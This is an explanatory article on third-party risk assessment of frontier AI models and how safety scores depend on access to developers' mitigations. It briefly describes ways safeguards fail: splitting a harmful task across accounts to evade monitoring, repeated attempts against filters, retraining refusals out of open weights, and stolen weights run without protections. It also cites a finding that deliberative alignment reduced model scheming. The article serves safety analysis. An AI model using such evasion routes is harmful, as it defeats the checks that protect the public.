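# How third-party risk assessments of AI models depend on access to developers' mitigations

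## What do third parties assess, and where do developers' mitigations come in?

In a third-party assessment, a body that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer judges the risk from an AI model or the company behind it. These assessors include government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation; small specialist organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular; academics; and groups that publish rankings of AI companies. Most focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that perform at or near the best level available, and on severe harms such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or deception by the model itself.

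Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. But a company preparing to launch a model has a stake in the results, which is the main reason to have third parties assess it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Few assessments looked at developers' mitigations, meaning anything a developer does to reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its output, banning accounts or guarding its files. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had already listed safety and security practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information.

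An outside assessor often knows a fair amount about what a model can do but much less about the mitigations meant to stop people from doing harm with it. How much that matters depends on what the assessor is trying to measure.

### Capability, residual risk and practices

A "risk score" may be based on a measurement of the model's capability, an estimate of its residual risk, a grade for the developer's practices, or sometimes an unspecified mix of these.

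Capability is what the model can do. Testers measure it by giving the model tasks, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and counting the successes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that these results cannot measure risk on their own. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this definition to AI. A successful exploit in a test establishes neither the probability nor the severity of harm, because it doesn't show how many people would ask for such code, how many would get an answer from the product on sale, or what they would manage to do with it.

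Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations, given how well they work in practice. The public, insurers and regulators mostly want to know about this risk, and it is the hardest of these things for outsiders to measure.

A developer's practices are how it does its safety work, including which dangers it tests for, who can stop a release, and what happens after an incident. Many developers describe some of these practices in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at given thresholds. An index that grades companies on their publications measures only the published part of their practices.

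Assessments of a model's capabilities, its risk, and its developer's framework and practices can differ. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls around a model with worrying raw capabilities may keep its risk low. A careless company with a weak model poses no great danger this year but still deserves a poor grade for its practices. A company can also publish an exemplary framework and then ignore it.

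According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers themselves mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so an outsider who adopts their vocabulary can easily mistake an assessment of capability for one of risk. Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake an "abstraction error", in which a finding is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. In one of their examples, an audit accurately describes a company's well-controlled public product but would mislead anyone who took it as an assessment of the whole company, because the company's internal tools have broader permissions and weaker controls.

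### The layers of mitigation

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on servers it controls, and can place protections at several points. Outsiders can see some of these protections far better than others.

| Layer | What an outsider can read | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data filtering | Sometimes a general description | Only indirectly, by quizzing the model |
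| Refusal training | Test results in system cards | Yes, with an ordinary account |
| Input and output classifiers | That they exist, and some results | Yes, but usually only in combination with refusal training |
| Identity checks and account monitoring | Usage policies, occasional reports of misuse | The sign-up checks; the monitoring hardly at all |
| Security of the weights | Broad commitments | No |
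| Controls on internal use | Very little | No |

Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model learns from it. The evidence that Ziosi and colleagues review suggests that filtering can durably keep knowledge of complex scientific subjects out of a model, but is less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Its effect is difficult to check from outside, because a refusal to answer a question about toxins looks much like a lack of knowledge.

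Refusal training adjusts the finished model so that it turns down harmful requests. Anyone can probe it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies. Classifiers are separate programs that read the user's prompt or the model's answer and block what they judge dangerous. When a response is blocked, a tester often can't tell whether refusal training or a classifier was responsible, which matters if the developer later loosens one of them.

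Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. It is the natural defence against an attack that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Researchers demonstrated this attack before investigators found it in real use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring reduces risk only if somebody acts on the alerts. Outsiders see neither the alerts nor the response. To test monitoring properly, an evaluator would have to behave like an attacker for some time and risk losing the account.

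The remaining mitigations operate inside the company. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft. Controls on internal use determine which employees and automated systems can run an unreleased model, what permissions they have, and who supervises them. Outsiders can't lawfully test the security by trying to break in, and they have no product to test when a model is only used internally. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about public releases, though the most advanced systems often go into internal use first.

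Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a filter also shows people how to get around it. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to publish less about certain safeguards as misuse grows. More disclosure would help with several rows of the table, but it could not fill all of them.

### Inherent risk, residual risk and a sum

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no mitigations in place. If mitigations stop a share *m* of it, then

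residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − *m*).

If the inherent risk is 100 units, where a unit is a fixed amount of expected harm, mitigations that stop half of it leave 50 units, and mitigations that stop 99% leave 1 unit. An assessor who has measured the inherent risk perfectly, but knows only that the mitigations stop between 50% and 99% of it, is therefore left with a fiftyfold range for the residual risk. Uncertainty about the inherent risk widens that range. If the inherent risk could be anything from 50 to 200 units, the residual risk could be anything from half a unit to 100 units.

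Raising the effectiveness of a developer's protections from 50% to 51% barely changes the remaining risk, whereas raising it from 98% to 99% halves that risk. So the better the protections are, the more precisely an assessor has to know their effectiveness to say how much risk is left.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Feakins and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. That is an *m* of more than 90%, but only for one layer and one kind of behaviour, under test conditions. More generally, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence that mitigations work severely limited, because many of the controls are new and some have no sustained record of use. Developers are partly guessing too. In one safety framework quoted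 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises to keep residual risk at acceptable levels, based on test evidence and "expert-driven estimates of other parameters".

Calculating *m* by multiplying the layers together assumes that they fail independently, so that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose there are three layers, and each stops 80% of harmful attempts when tested alone. If they fail independently, 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 units, remain. If the same attempts get past all three, 20 units remain, which is twenty-five times as much. The calculation should therefore use the share of attempts the second layer stops *among those that got through the first*, which testing each layer in isolation does not measure.

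Different mitigations are likely to fail in some of the same situations. Models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text, and a classifier trained on similar text may well have the same gap. Theft is the extreme case, because someone who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers, identity checks or account monitoring.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Whether the attacker can make that many depends on how soon the developer notices and closes the account. The effect of the layers an outsider can test therefore depends on the developer's account monitoring, which is mostly closed to outside testing.

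### Steps of access

Each further step of access lets an assessor replace an assumption in that sum with some evidence.

Third parties first assess public documents: system cards, safety frameworks, policies, and whatever others have written about the company. A grade or number based only on these is a documentation-based score. It can reflect what a developer has claimed about its mitigations, but it provides no independent check of whether they work.

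An assessor with access only to the public product can do black-box testing, sending inputs and reading outputs as any user can. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety, since a more skilled attacker might have succeeded. Testing the public product also gives a poor measure of inherent risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a released model's guardrails can hide the full extent of its capabilities, and that query limits may leave testers with too few results for statistical significance.

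Beyond this point the assessor needs the developer's help, which makes the work a cooperative assessment. The developer can share confidential documents, which might include internal test results, descriptions of the safeguards and unredacted risk reports. These documents tell the assessor about the layers that no outsider can test, although the assessor still has to rely on the developer's own account.

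Safeguards-off access is access to a version of the model with some or all mitigations disabled. This is often a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, and the developer may also switch off the classifiers. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for putting an upper bound on a system's potential risk. An assessor can also run the same tasks with the safeguards on and then off to estimate how much those safeguards stop, which directly measures part of *m*.

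Staff interviews and internal records, such as incident reports and decision logs, show whether people follow the written procedures. There is hardly any other way to find this out for controls on internal use.

Assessors do not have to move through these levels of access in order. One team may get a helpful-only model with almost no paperwork, while another gets extensive paperwork but no helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it and time to work as separate matters. Time is often the most limited of the three. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals and "white-box" access a full one, but neither term indicates whether the safeguards were on. Charnock and colleagues count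 queries to a helpful-only model as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put helpful-only models in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

Few assessors had been given much access when Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. The deepest arrangements they knew of involved testing through the developer's interface, some non-public documents, access to the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions of the model, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. They propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence a given depth of access can support.

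### Why open-weight models differ

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Most of the layers in the table then no longer apply. Classifiers and account monitoring are part of the service around a model, so a person who runs the weights at home can do without them. Securing the weights has no purpose after publication. Refusal training remains in the published model, but users can remove it by training the model a little further. Ziosi and colleagues say that "unlearning", a family of methods for deleting dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has the same weakness, because further training or a clever prompt can bring the knowledge back.

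Public weights make residual risk much easier for an outside assessor to estimate. There is little hidden mitigation left to credit, so *m* is close to zero against a determined user, and residual risk is close to inherent risk. The assessor can also produce the safeguards-off version without asking anyone. A closed model's safeguards may score low only because the developer didn't disclose them, but that explanation is much less plausible when the weights are public.

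Assessments of open-weight models can still depend on access to the developer's mitigations. Data filtering can survive release, and a developer may have done more of it than it has described, though testers should see its effects when they try to train the missing knowledge back in. A developer may also host its own open-weight model behind filters, but these protect only against misuse of that service, not of copies elsewhere. Inherent risk is also less settled, because other people can add capabilities after release that the developer never tested. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposal to closed-weight models for reasons like these, since both the access problems and the mitigations are different once the weights are released.

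If someone steals a closed model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's public-facing safeguards, as a user of an open-weight model can. An assessor who credits those safeguards is therefore also relying on the security of the weights, about which there is little public information beyond broad commitments.

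## How is a risk score built from public documents?

An assessor who has only public documents cannot measure what share of harm a developer's mitigations stop, so the score has to rest on what can be judged from the documents. The assessor picks a list of indicators, collects evidence on each, grades the evidence, weights the grades, and combines them into a number or a letter. A mitigation can be left out of the score at any of these steps, because nobody has published anything about it or because the assessor has no indicator for it.

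Three scores from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores developers' safety frameworks, and its researchers explain the method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* in 2025. It assesses specialised software for tasks such as protein design, not companies.

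### Choosing the indicators

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI.

| Domain | Indicators | Where mitigations enter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Through checks on them, such as outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, protection against users who retrain the model, watermarks, the record of incidents |
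| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The measures a developer commits to in writing |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Monitoring and control of models in use inside the company |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Indirectly, through company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Hardly at all, since this domain is mostly about disclosure and public positions |

The institute chose indicators on which public evidence distinguishes companies, so it left out some important mitigations. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights, so the institute looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. This is a poor substitute, because a company can test a model's hacking skills thoroughly and still store the weights carelessly. Companies do get some credit for security through their frameworks. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind, for instance,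 for using security levels defined by RAND, but could not check whether the company meets them.

The index grades companies on their practices. None of its 37 indicators measures how dangerous a company's models are, so the ranking is not a list of the safest models. Anthropic has the highest grade of the nine companies, although the introduction to the index describes how its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Capability matters mainly at an earlier stage, when the institute decides which companies to include. It consulted a public leaderboard from 11 April 2026, considered continued investment in frontier systems, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

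SaferAI's researchers use 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Most mitigations belong under risk treatment, which covers security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that the model itself won't behave dangerously.

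Risk analysis also covers mitigations, through what SaferAI calls key control indicators, which are measurable signs of how well a mitigation works. For example, a developer might commit to blocking a stated share of test attacks before it releases a model above a certain capability. That share is close to a figure for *m*, the share of harm that mitigations stop. But the researchers check whether the developer has set such a target, and they can't tell from a framework alone whether the developer's mitigations meet it.

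### Collecting the evidence

For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI used all the public documents it could find, including system cards and research papers. It now uses only the frameworks. The researchers give three reasons: a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a system card may record something done once; large companies publish more and would benefit from volume alone; and system cards vary too much in detail, even within one company, to compare fairly.

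These are good reasons, but the change excludes evidence about mitigations that developers have described elsewhere. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of tasks. The researchers say it is unclear whether to credit such a practice if the current framework doesn't mention it, because the company may have stopped doing it. Under the same rule, a filter gets no credit for excellent test results that appear only in a system card.

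The Future of Life Institute uses a much wider range of sources. Its staff collected system cards, papers, policies, interviews, testimony, news reports and the results of other people's tests, up to 3 June 2026. They also drew on AI Lab Watch's existing tracking of companies' safety research. SaferAI supplied its evidence on safety frameworks, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped analyze whistleblowing policies.

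The institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the institute published their answers. Because of the survey, the index is mainly, but not purely, based on documentation. The survey covers mitigations only thinly, however. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies and only three concern internal deployments, about which outsiders have the least information. The institute can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

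Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the developer's account. In the Current Harms domain, reviewers see how each company's flagship model performed on safety benchmarks run by outside groups such as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Refusal training affects these results whether or not the developer has described it, so an undisclosed mitigation can raise a grade. But benchmarks are a weak test of the other layers, because a model's answers to a fixed list of prompts reveal little about whether the company would notice a determined attacker. One of the institute's reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

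News reports and lawsuits supply the rest of the independent evidence. They mostly reveal failures, because journalists have nothing to report when a safeguard works.

### Grading a promise and grading a practice

SaferAI gives each framework one of seven marks on each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means that the developer doesn't mention the subject, 25% that it addresses the subject partially, and 75% that it addresses it in substantial detail. Firm language such as "we will" earns a higher mark than hedged language such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring on three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria produced 780 marks, and the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each.

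A reader can therefore trace any mark back to the sentence it was based on, but what the mark means is less clear. The definitions of the higher marks refer to implementation that "appears" thorough or complete, although the researchers read only the frameworks and could not observe any implementation. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit because their frameworks don't mention an internal audit function, but they may still have one.

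*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how scores based on published frameworks can be wrong in both directions. A developer with strong internal controls but a short framework will score too low, and one that writes a good framework but doesn't follow it will score too high. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. Even commitments that developers keep may achieve little. A developer can earn points for defining a capability threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also hire outside auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

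SaferAI defends its criteria on the grounds that they cover things developers ought to put in writing. If a framework describes inadequate risk management, the public has a legitimate complaint even if the company does better in private, because outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment it never made. Frameworks also have some legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

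Developers could raise their scores a lot by redrafting their frameworks. The median framework scores 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scores 34%. A developer that copied the strongest existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without changing any filter or access control. The researchers say that closing this gap could substantially improve safety, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. The scores are therefore good evidence of what developers have committed to but weak evidence of what they do.

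beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI as saying it rates companies' "risk management practices". That may have been a fair description of the 2024 ratings, which used broader evidence, but "published commitments" would be more accurate for the current method.

A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts assigns the grades for the Future of Life Institute. Each panelist graded the domains closest to their expertise, giving every company one letter grade from A to F in each of those domains. The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could pass or all could fail. Reviewers could also explain their grades in writing.

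Because these reviewers see evidence beyond the frameworks, they can mark a company down when its conduct contradicts its policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. They could do this only because the enforcement had become public. A company that quietly ignores its own rules on internal access would probably keep its credit for having them.

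These choices affect how developers rank. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's researchers attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Meta describes threat scenarios and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind uses more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch also counts factors such as published safety research, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

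Two assessors can rank companies in the same order and still give them very different marks. The institute's panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, about 63% of the top mark on the panel's scale, while SaferAI gave it 34%. This may be partly because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, though the panel disliked the new version's weaker commitment to pausing development. The benchmark probably matters more, because SaferAI deliberately measures young companies against what it considers standard in industries with decades of experience. The two results are also not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, and its own panel did only the scoring.

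### Weights and averages

SaferAI's overall score is the simple average of a framework's scores on the four dimensions. Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. Anthropic scored 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for governance, which average to 34%. Readers can recalculate the overall score with different weights. If risk treatment counts for half the total and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, Google DeepMind rises to about 23% and overtakes Meta, which stays at about 21%.

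An average also lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. Microsoft's framework scores 18% overall and xAI's scores 16%, but on risk treatment, where most of the mitigations are, Microsoft's scores 28% and xAI's scores 5%. xAI's framework makes up most of the difference by scoring better on identifying and analysing risks, even though a careful description of a threat can't compensate for a missing safeguard against it.

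The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides which indicators matter most. This is sensible where one terrible finding should outweigh several routine ones, but outsiders can't tell how much a given mitigation contributed to a grade. One reviewer may have given protection against retraining a lot of weight while another ignored it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score.

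The published letters are too coarse to reproduce the result. The institute uses the American grade-point system, in which a B is worth 3.0, a B+ 3.3 and a B- 2.7. Anthropic's grades convert as follows:

| Domain | Letter | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance & Accountability | B | 3.0 |
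| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| **Average** | | **2.55** |

Scores calculated from the letter grades are lower than the published scores for all nine companies, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. This is probably because the institute rounds down, giving a company the highest letter whose value its average has reached. For example, it gives Anthropic's published score of 2.66 a C+ (2.3), though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). The gap tends to be greatest near the bottom, because an F covers every average from zero up to 0.7.

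Rounding can even change the order of the companies. Scores calculated from the letter grades put Alibaba Cloud (0.68) ahead of Z.ai (0.57), but the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.88 to 0.87. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's report gives it a C in the results table but a C+ in the text beside it. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, so a C would be a drop.

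The letter grades also don't show how much reviewers disagreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C+ may mean that every reviewer gave a C+, or that one gave a B and another a C-, which average 2.35. When most of the evidence in a domain is undisclosed, the spread between reviewers' grades would be about the most useful thing to know.

Disclosure counts directly towards the overall grade, because Information Sharing makes up a sixth of it. A company can raise its score in that category by publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions its products give a model), reporting to the G7's voluntary scheme, signing the EU's code of practice, or answering the institute's own survey. Several of these steps are worthwhile, but taking them is different from stopping an attack.

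The domain has a modest direct effect on most companies' scores. Removing it and averaging the letter grades for the other five lowers every company's score by at most 0.15 points and doesn't change their order. For Mistral, it removes the only grade above an F.

The indirect effect is probably much larger. Companies' own publications are the main evidence for nearly every other domain too, and companies score higher on some indicators for being open, including one on how transparently they describe their methods for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. The institute lists OpenAI's regular reports on disrupting malicious users among the company's achievements. If OpenAI did the same monitoring but published nothing about it, misuse would be just as hard, but reviewers couldn't give the company credit for it.

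### Scoring biological tools

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) comes closer to measuring inherent risk. It covers programs that work directly with biological data, for example to design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate. The team defined eight categories of tool and then looked for examples. A literature search found 890, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The team narrowed these to 367 with potential frontier capabilities, and then to 57 chosen to cover a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

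The team assessed each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning what it could contribute to causing biological harm, and on its maturity and availability, which bear on whether someone could get the tool and make it work. The team combined these into a composite score and sorted the tools into three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 were "Amber", deserving a closer look case by case. The team recommended no immediate action for the remaining 29.

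Safeguards were not one of the scored components. Zakaria mentions them only later, in the recommendations, one of which is to invest in technical safeguards and oversight. If two tools were equally capable and equally easy to obtain, but the developer of one had added a filter that blocks designs resembling known toxins, both would get the same score.

Availability reflects one kind of mitigation, limiting who can use the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, contrasts AlphaProteo, which Google DeepMind restricts to selected researchers, with ConoDL, whose weights anyone can download. Restricting access to selected researchers should lower a tool's availability score, but availability alone doesn't show how carefully the developer vets those researchers or monitors what they do.

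Leaving out safeguards probably distorts this index less than it would distort a score for commercial chatbots, because few biological AI tools have safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, which corresponds to 8 of the 13 in the Red band. Users can generally remove the protections from such tools, as they can with open-weight models. The report also cites a separate survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Applying the same two-part method to a well-protected closed model would give a figure near its inherent risk, not its residual risk.

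Capability and availability also don't measure how bad the outcome would be. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes risk tiers that add the potential consequences of the biological function involved. It presents these tiers as a guide for coordinating policy, and explicitly not as a validated scoring system. The same caution applies to the *Global Risk Index*. Zakaria presents its scoring as a way to decide which tools need deeper assessment, including evaluations and red-teaming, so a Red label is a reason to test a tool and is not itself based on testing.

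Outsiders cannot easily check the individual scores, because the index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people who want to do harm find suitable tools. They wanted to study how governments regulate protein engineering, the category with the most tools in need of immediate action, and had to assemble a substitute list from other databases. SaferAI can publish the reasoning behind all 780 of its marks because a weak sentence in a safety framework would not help an attacker much, whereas a ranked list of dangerous biological tools might.

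RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to keep the assessments up to date. RAND plans to automate searches for new tools and use a specialised language model for preliminary screening based on technical descriptions, with experts reviewing the tools that matter most. This should help with a field that changes faster than a team can read about it, but it also makes the first screening depend heavily on what developers choose to write down. RAND will publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users.

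The observatory will also include a calculator that estimates a tool's risk and suggests voluntary safeguards, based on the tool's characteristics and the developer's deployment choices. Unlike the original index, this estimate can reflect mitigations, at least those that are part of how the developer deploys the tool. However, developers will supply the information themselves, and RAND says the result is not meant to serve as a safety certificate.

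## What does silence in the public record show?

If a developer has published nothing about how it monitors accounts, it may do no monitoring, or it may do a great deal without disclosing it. An assessor with only public documents cannot tell which. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem among the limitations of its *AI Safety Index*. Because companies control what they disclose, the institute finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It calls having to take official reports on trust "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved."

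Even with that warning, it is easy to treat missing information as a finding. The institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and it recommends that xAI build one. It also couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it recommends that the company establish clear authority. In both cases, the institute assumes that what reviewers couldn't see doesn't exist. That may well be true, but it is an inference from silence, and readers of the index can't tell how strong it is.

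This problem doesn't arise when an assessor is measuring disclosure itself. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers on 100 specific indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. A developer that doesn't disclose this information correctly scores zero on that indicator. The average total was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54. These scores measure how much developers disclose, so it would be a mistake to read them as measures of safety.

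### Two companies and ten indicators

Suppose an assessor looks for the same ten mitigations at two companies and counts them all equally.

| | Documented as present | Documented as absent | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Company B | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Company B has 60% of the mitigations. Company A's score depends on how the assessor treats the five blanks. If the assessor counts them as absent, Company A scores 4 out of 10 (40%) and ranks behind Company B, but if the assessor leaves them out, it scores 4 out of 5 (80%) and ranks ahead.

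A has 40% if none of the five undisclosed mitigations exist and 90% if all of them do, so the assessor knows only that A's figure is somewhere in that range. B's 60% falls within it, so the assessor can't tell which company is ahead. A is behind B if it has none or one of the undisclosed mitigations, level if it has two, and ahead if it has three or more.

This way of treating missing data comes from the economist Charles Manski, who calls it partial identification. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from a simple identity. The share of a whole group that has some property is

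(share among the observed × fraction observed) + (share among the unobserved × fraction unobserved).

The data supply every term except the share among the unobserved, which could be anything from 0 to 1. For company A, half the indicators are observed and 80% of those are present, so the limits are

lower: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.4

upper: 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9

The width of the range equals the fraction of indicators that are undisclosed, or their combined weight if the indicators are weighted differently. Reading the same documents more carefully won't narrow the range.

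An assessor who reports a single number has assumed a value for the missing term. Counting silence as absence sets it to 0. Leaving out the blanks sets it to 0.8, which assumes that the undisclosed mitigations are just like the disclosed ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski points out that no observed data can refute such an assumption, because it concerns only the cases nobody observed. He also proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger.

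Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough to rank A and B. If a regulator has confirmed that A has at least three of the five undisclosed mitigations, without naming them, A's range narrows to 70–90%. A then scores higher than B, even though the assessor still doesn't know A's exact score.

Scoring rules also affect what companies publish. If the assessor leaves out undisclosed items, B can raise its score from 60% to 100% by withdrawing its four admissions, without improving anything. Counting silence as zero removes that incentive and gives A a reason to publish whichever of the five mitigations it has. This is a decent argument for SaferAI's practice of giving a zero when a framework doesn't mention a subject. But scoring every blank as zero produces the lowest estimate of what a company does that is consistent with the public record, and it shouldn't be taken as the most likely one.

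Even the range depends on the documented claims being true. If one claimed mitigation at each company might not exist, A's range starts at 30%, and B's score becomes a range of 50% to 60%.

### The argument that silence is bad news

Economists have an argument for assuming the worst about company A. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about the number, but can be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with, say, three apples would have said "at least three" to get a higher price. By the same reasoning, a box described as holding "at least six" apples holds exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might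 as well state the true number.

With several sellers, the same logic applies to each in turn. The best one discloses to stand out, which makes the second best look bad unless it discloses too, and so on down the ranking. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes this as the "unraveling" argument. If it held for AI companies, every developer with decent account monitoring would have told the public about it, and only those without it would be silent. Company A's five blanks would be five missing mitigations, and 40% would be the right score.

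*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. This result depends on many assumptions about the seller and the buyer, and AI developers fit the assumptions about the seller badly.

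First, buyers must be able to check the seller's claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's claim to have "robust monitoring" is similarly vague, and if weak developers can make it as easily as strong ones, it doesn't distinguish between them. Grossman's remedy for qualities that buyers can't verify is a warranty against something they can observe. Few drivers can judge how well a car is built, but they all notice when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses a full warranty reveals that the car is poorly built. A warranty would probably work less well for the severe harms that frontier assessments cover, because they are rare and may be hard to trace to one company's model.

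The seller also has to know the quality of the product. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that when sellers' own tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller who learns the product is good says so, while one who learns it is bad stays silent and passes for a seller with no clear result. Buyers then can't treat silence as proof of low quality. Developers often lack clear results too, because there is so little evidence on how well mitigations work. If a developer doesn't publish a filter's success rate, the filter may have done badly, or nobody may have measured it properly.

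Readers may also not notice that anything is missing. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but nobody outside a developer can do that. A direct question helps somewhat, because it turns an unnoticed gap into a visible refusal. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks such questions on a few subjects, and in 2026 xAI failed to return it for the first time since the first edition. But a company may skip a voluntary questionnaire for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to spend staff time on it.

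Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of many facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This seems a fair way to read a system card, which can't include every test the company ran. If a card describes three successful tests of a filter, the reader should not assume that unreported tests went equally well.

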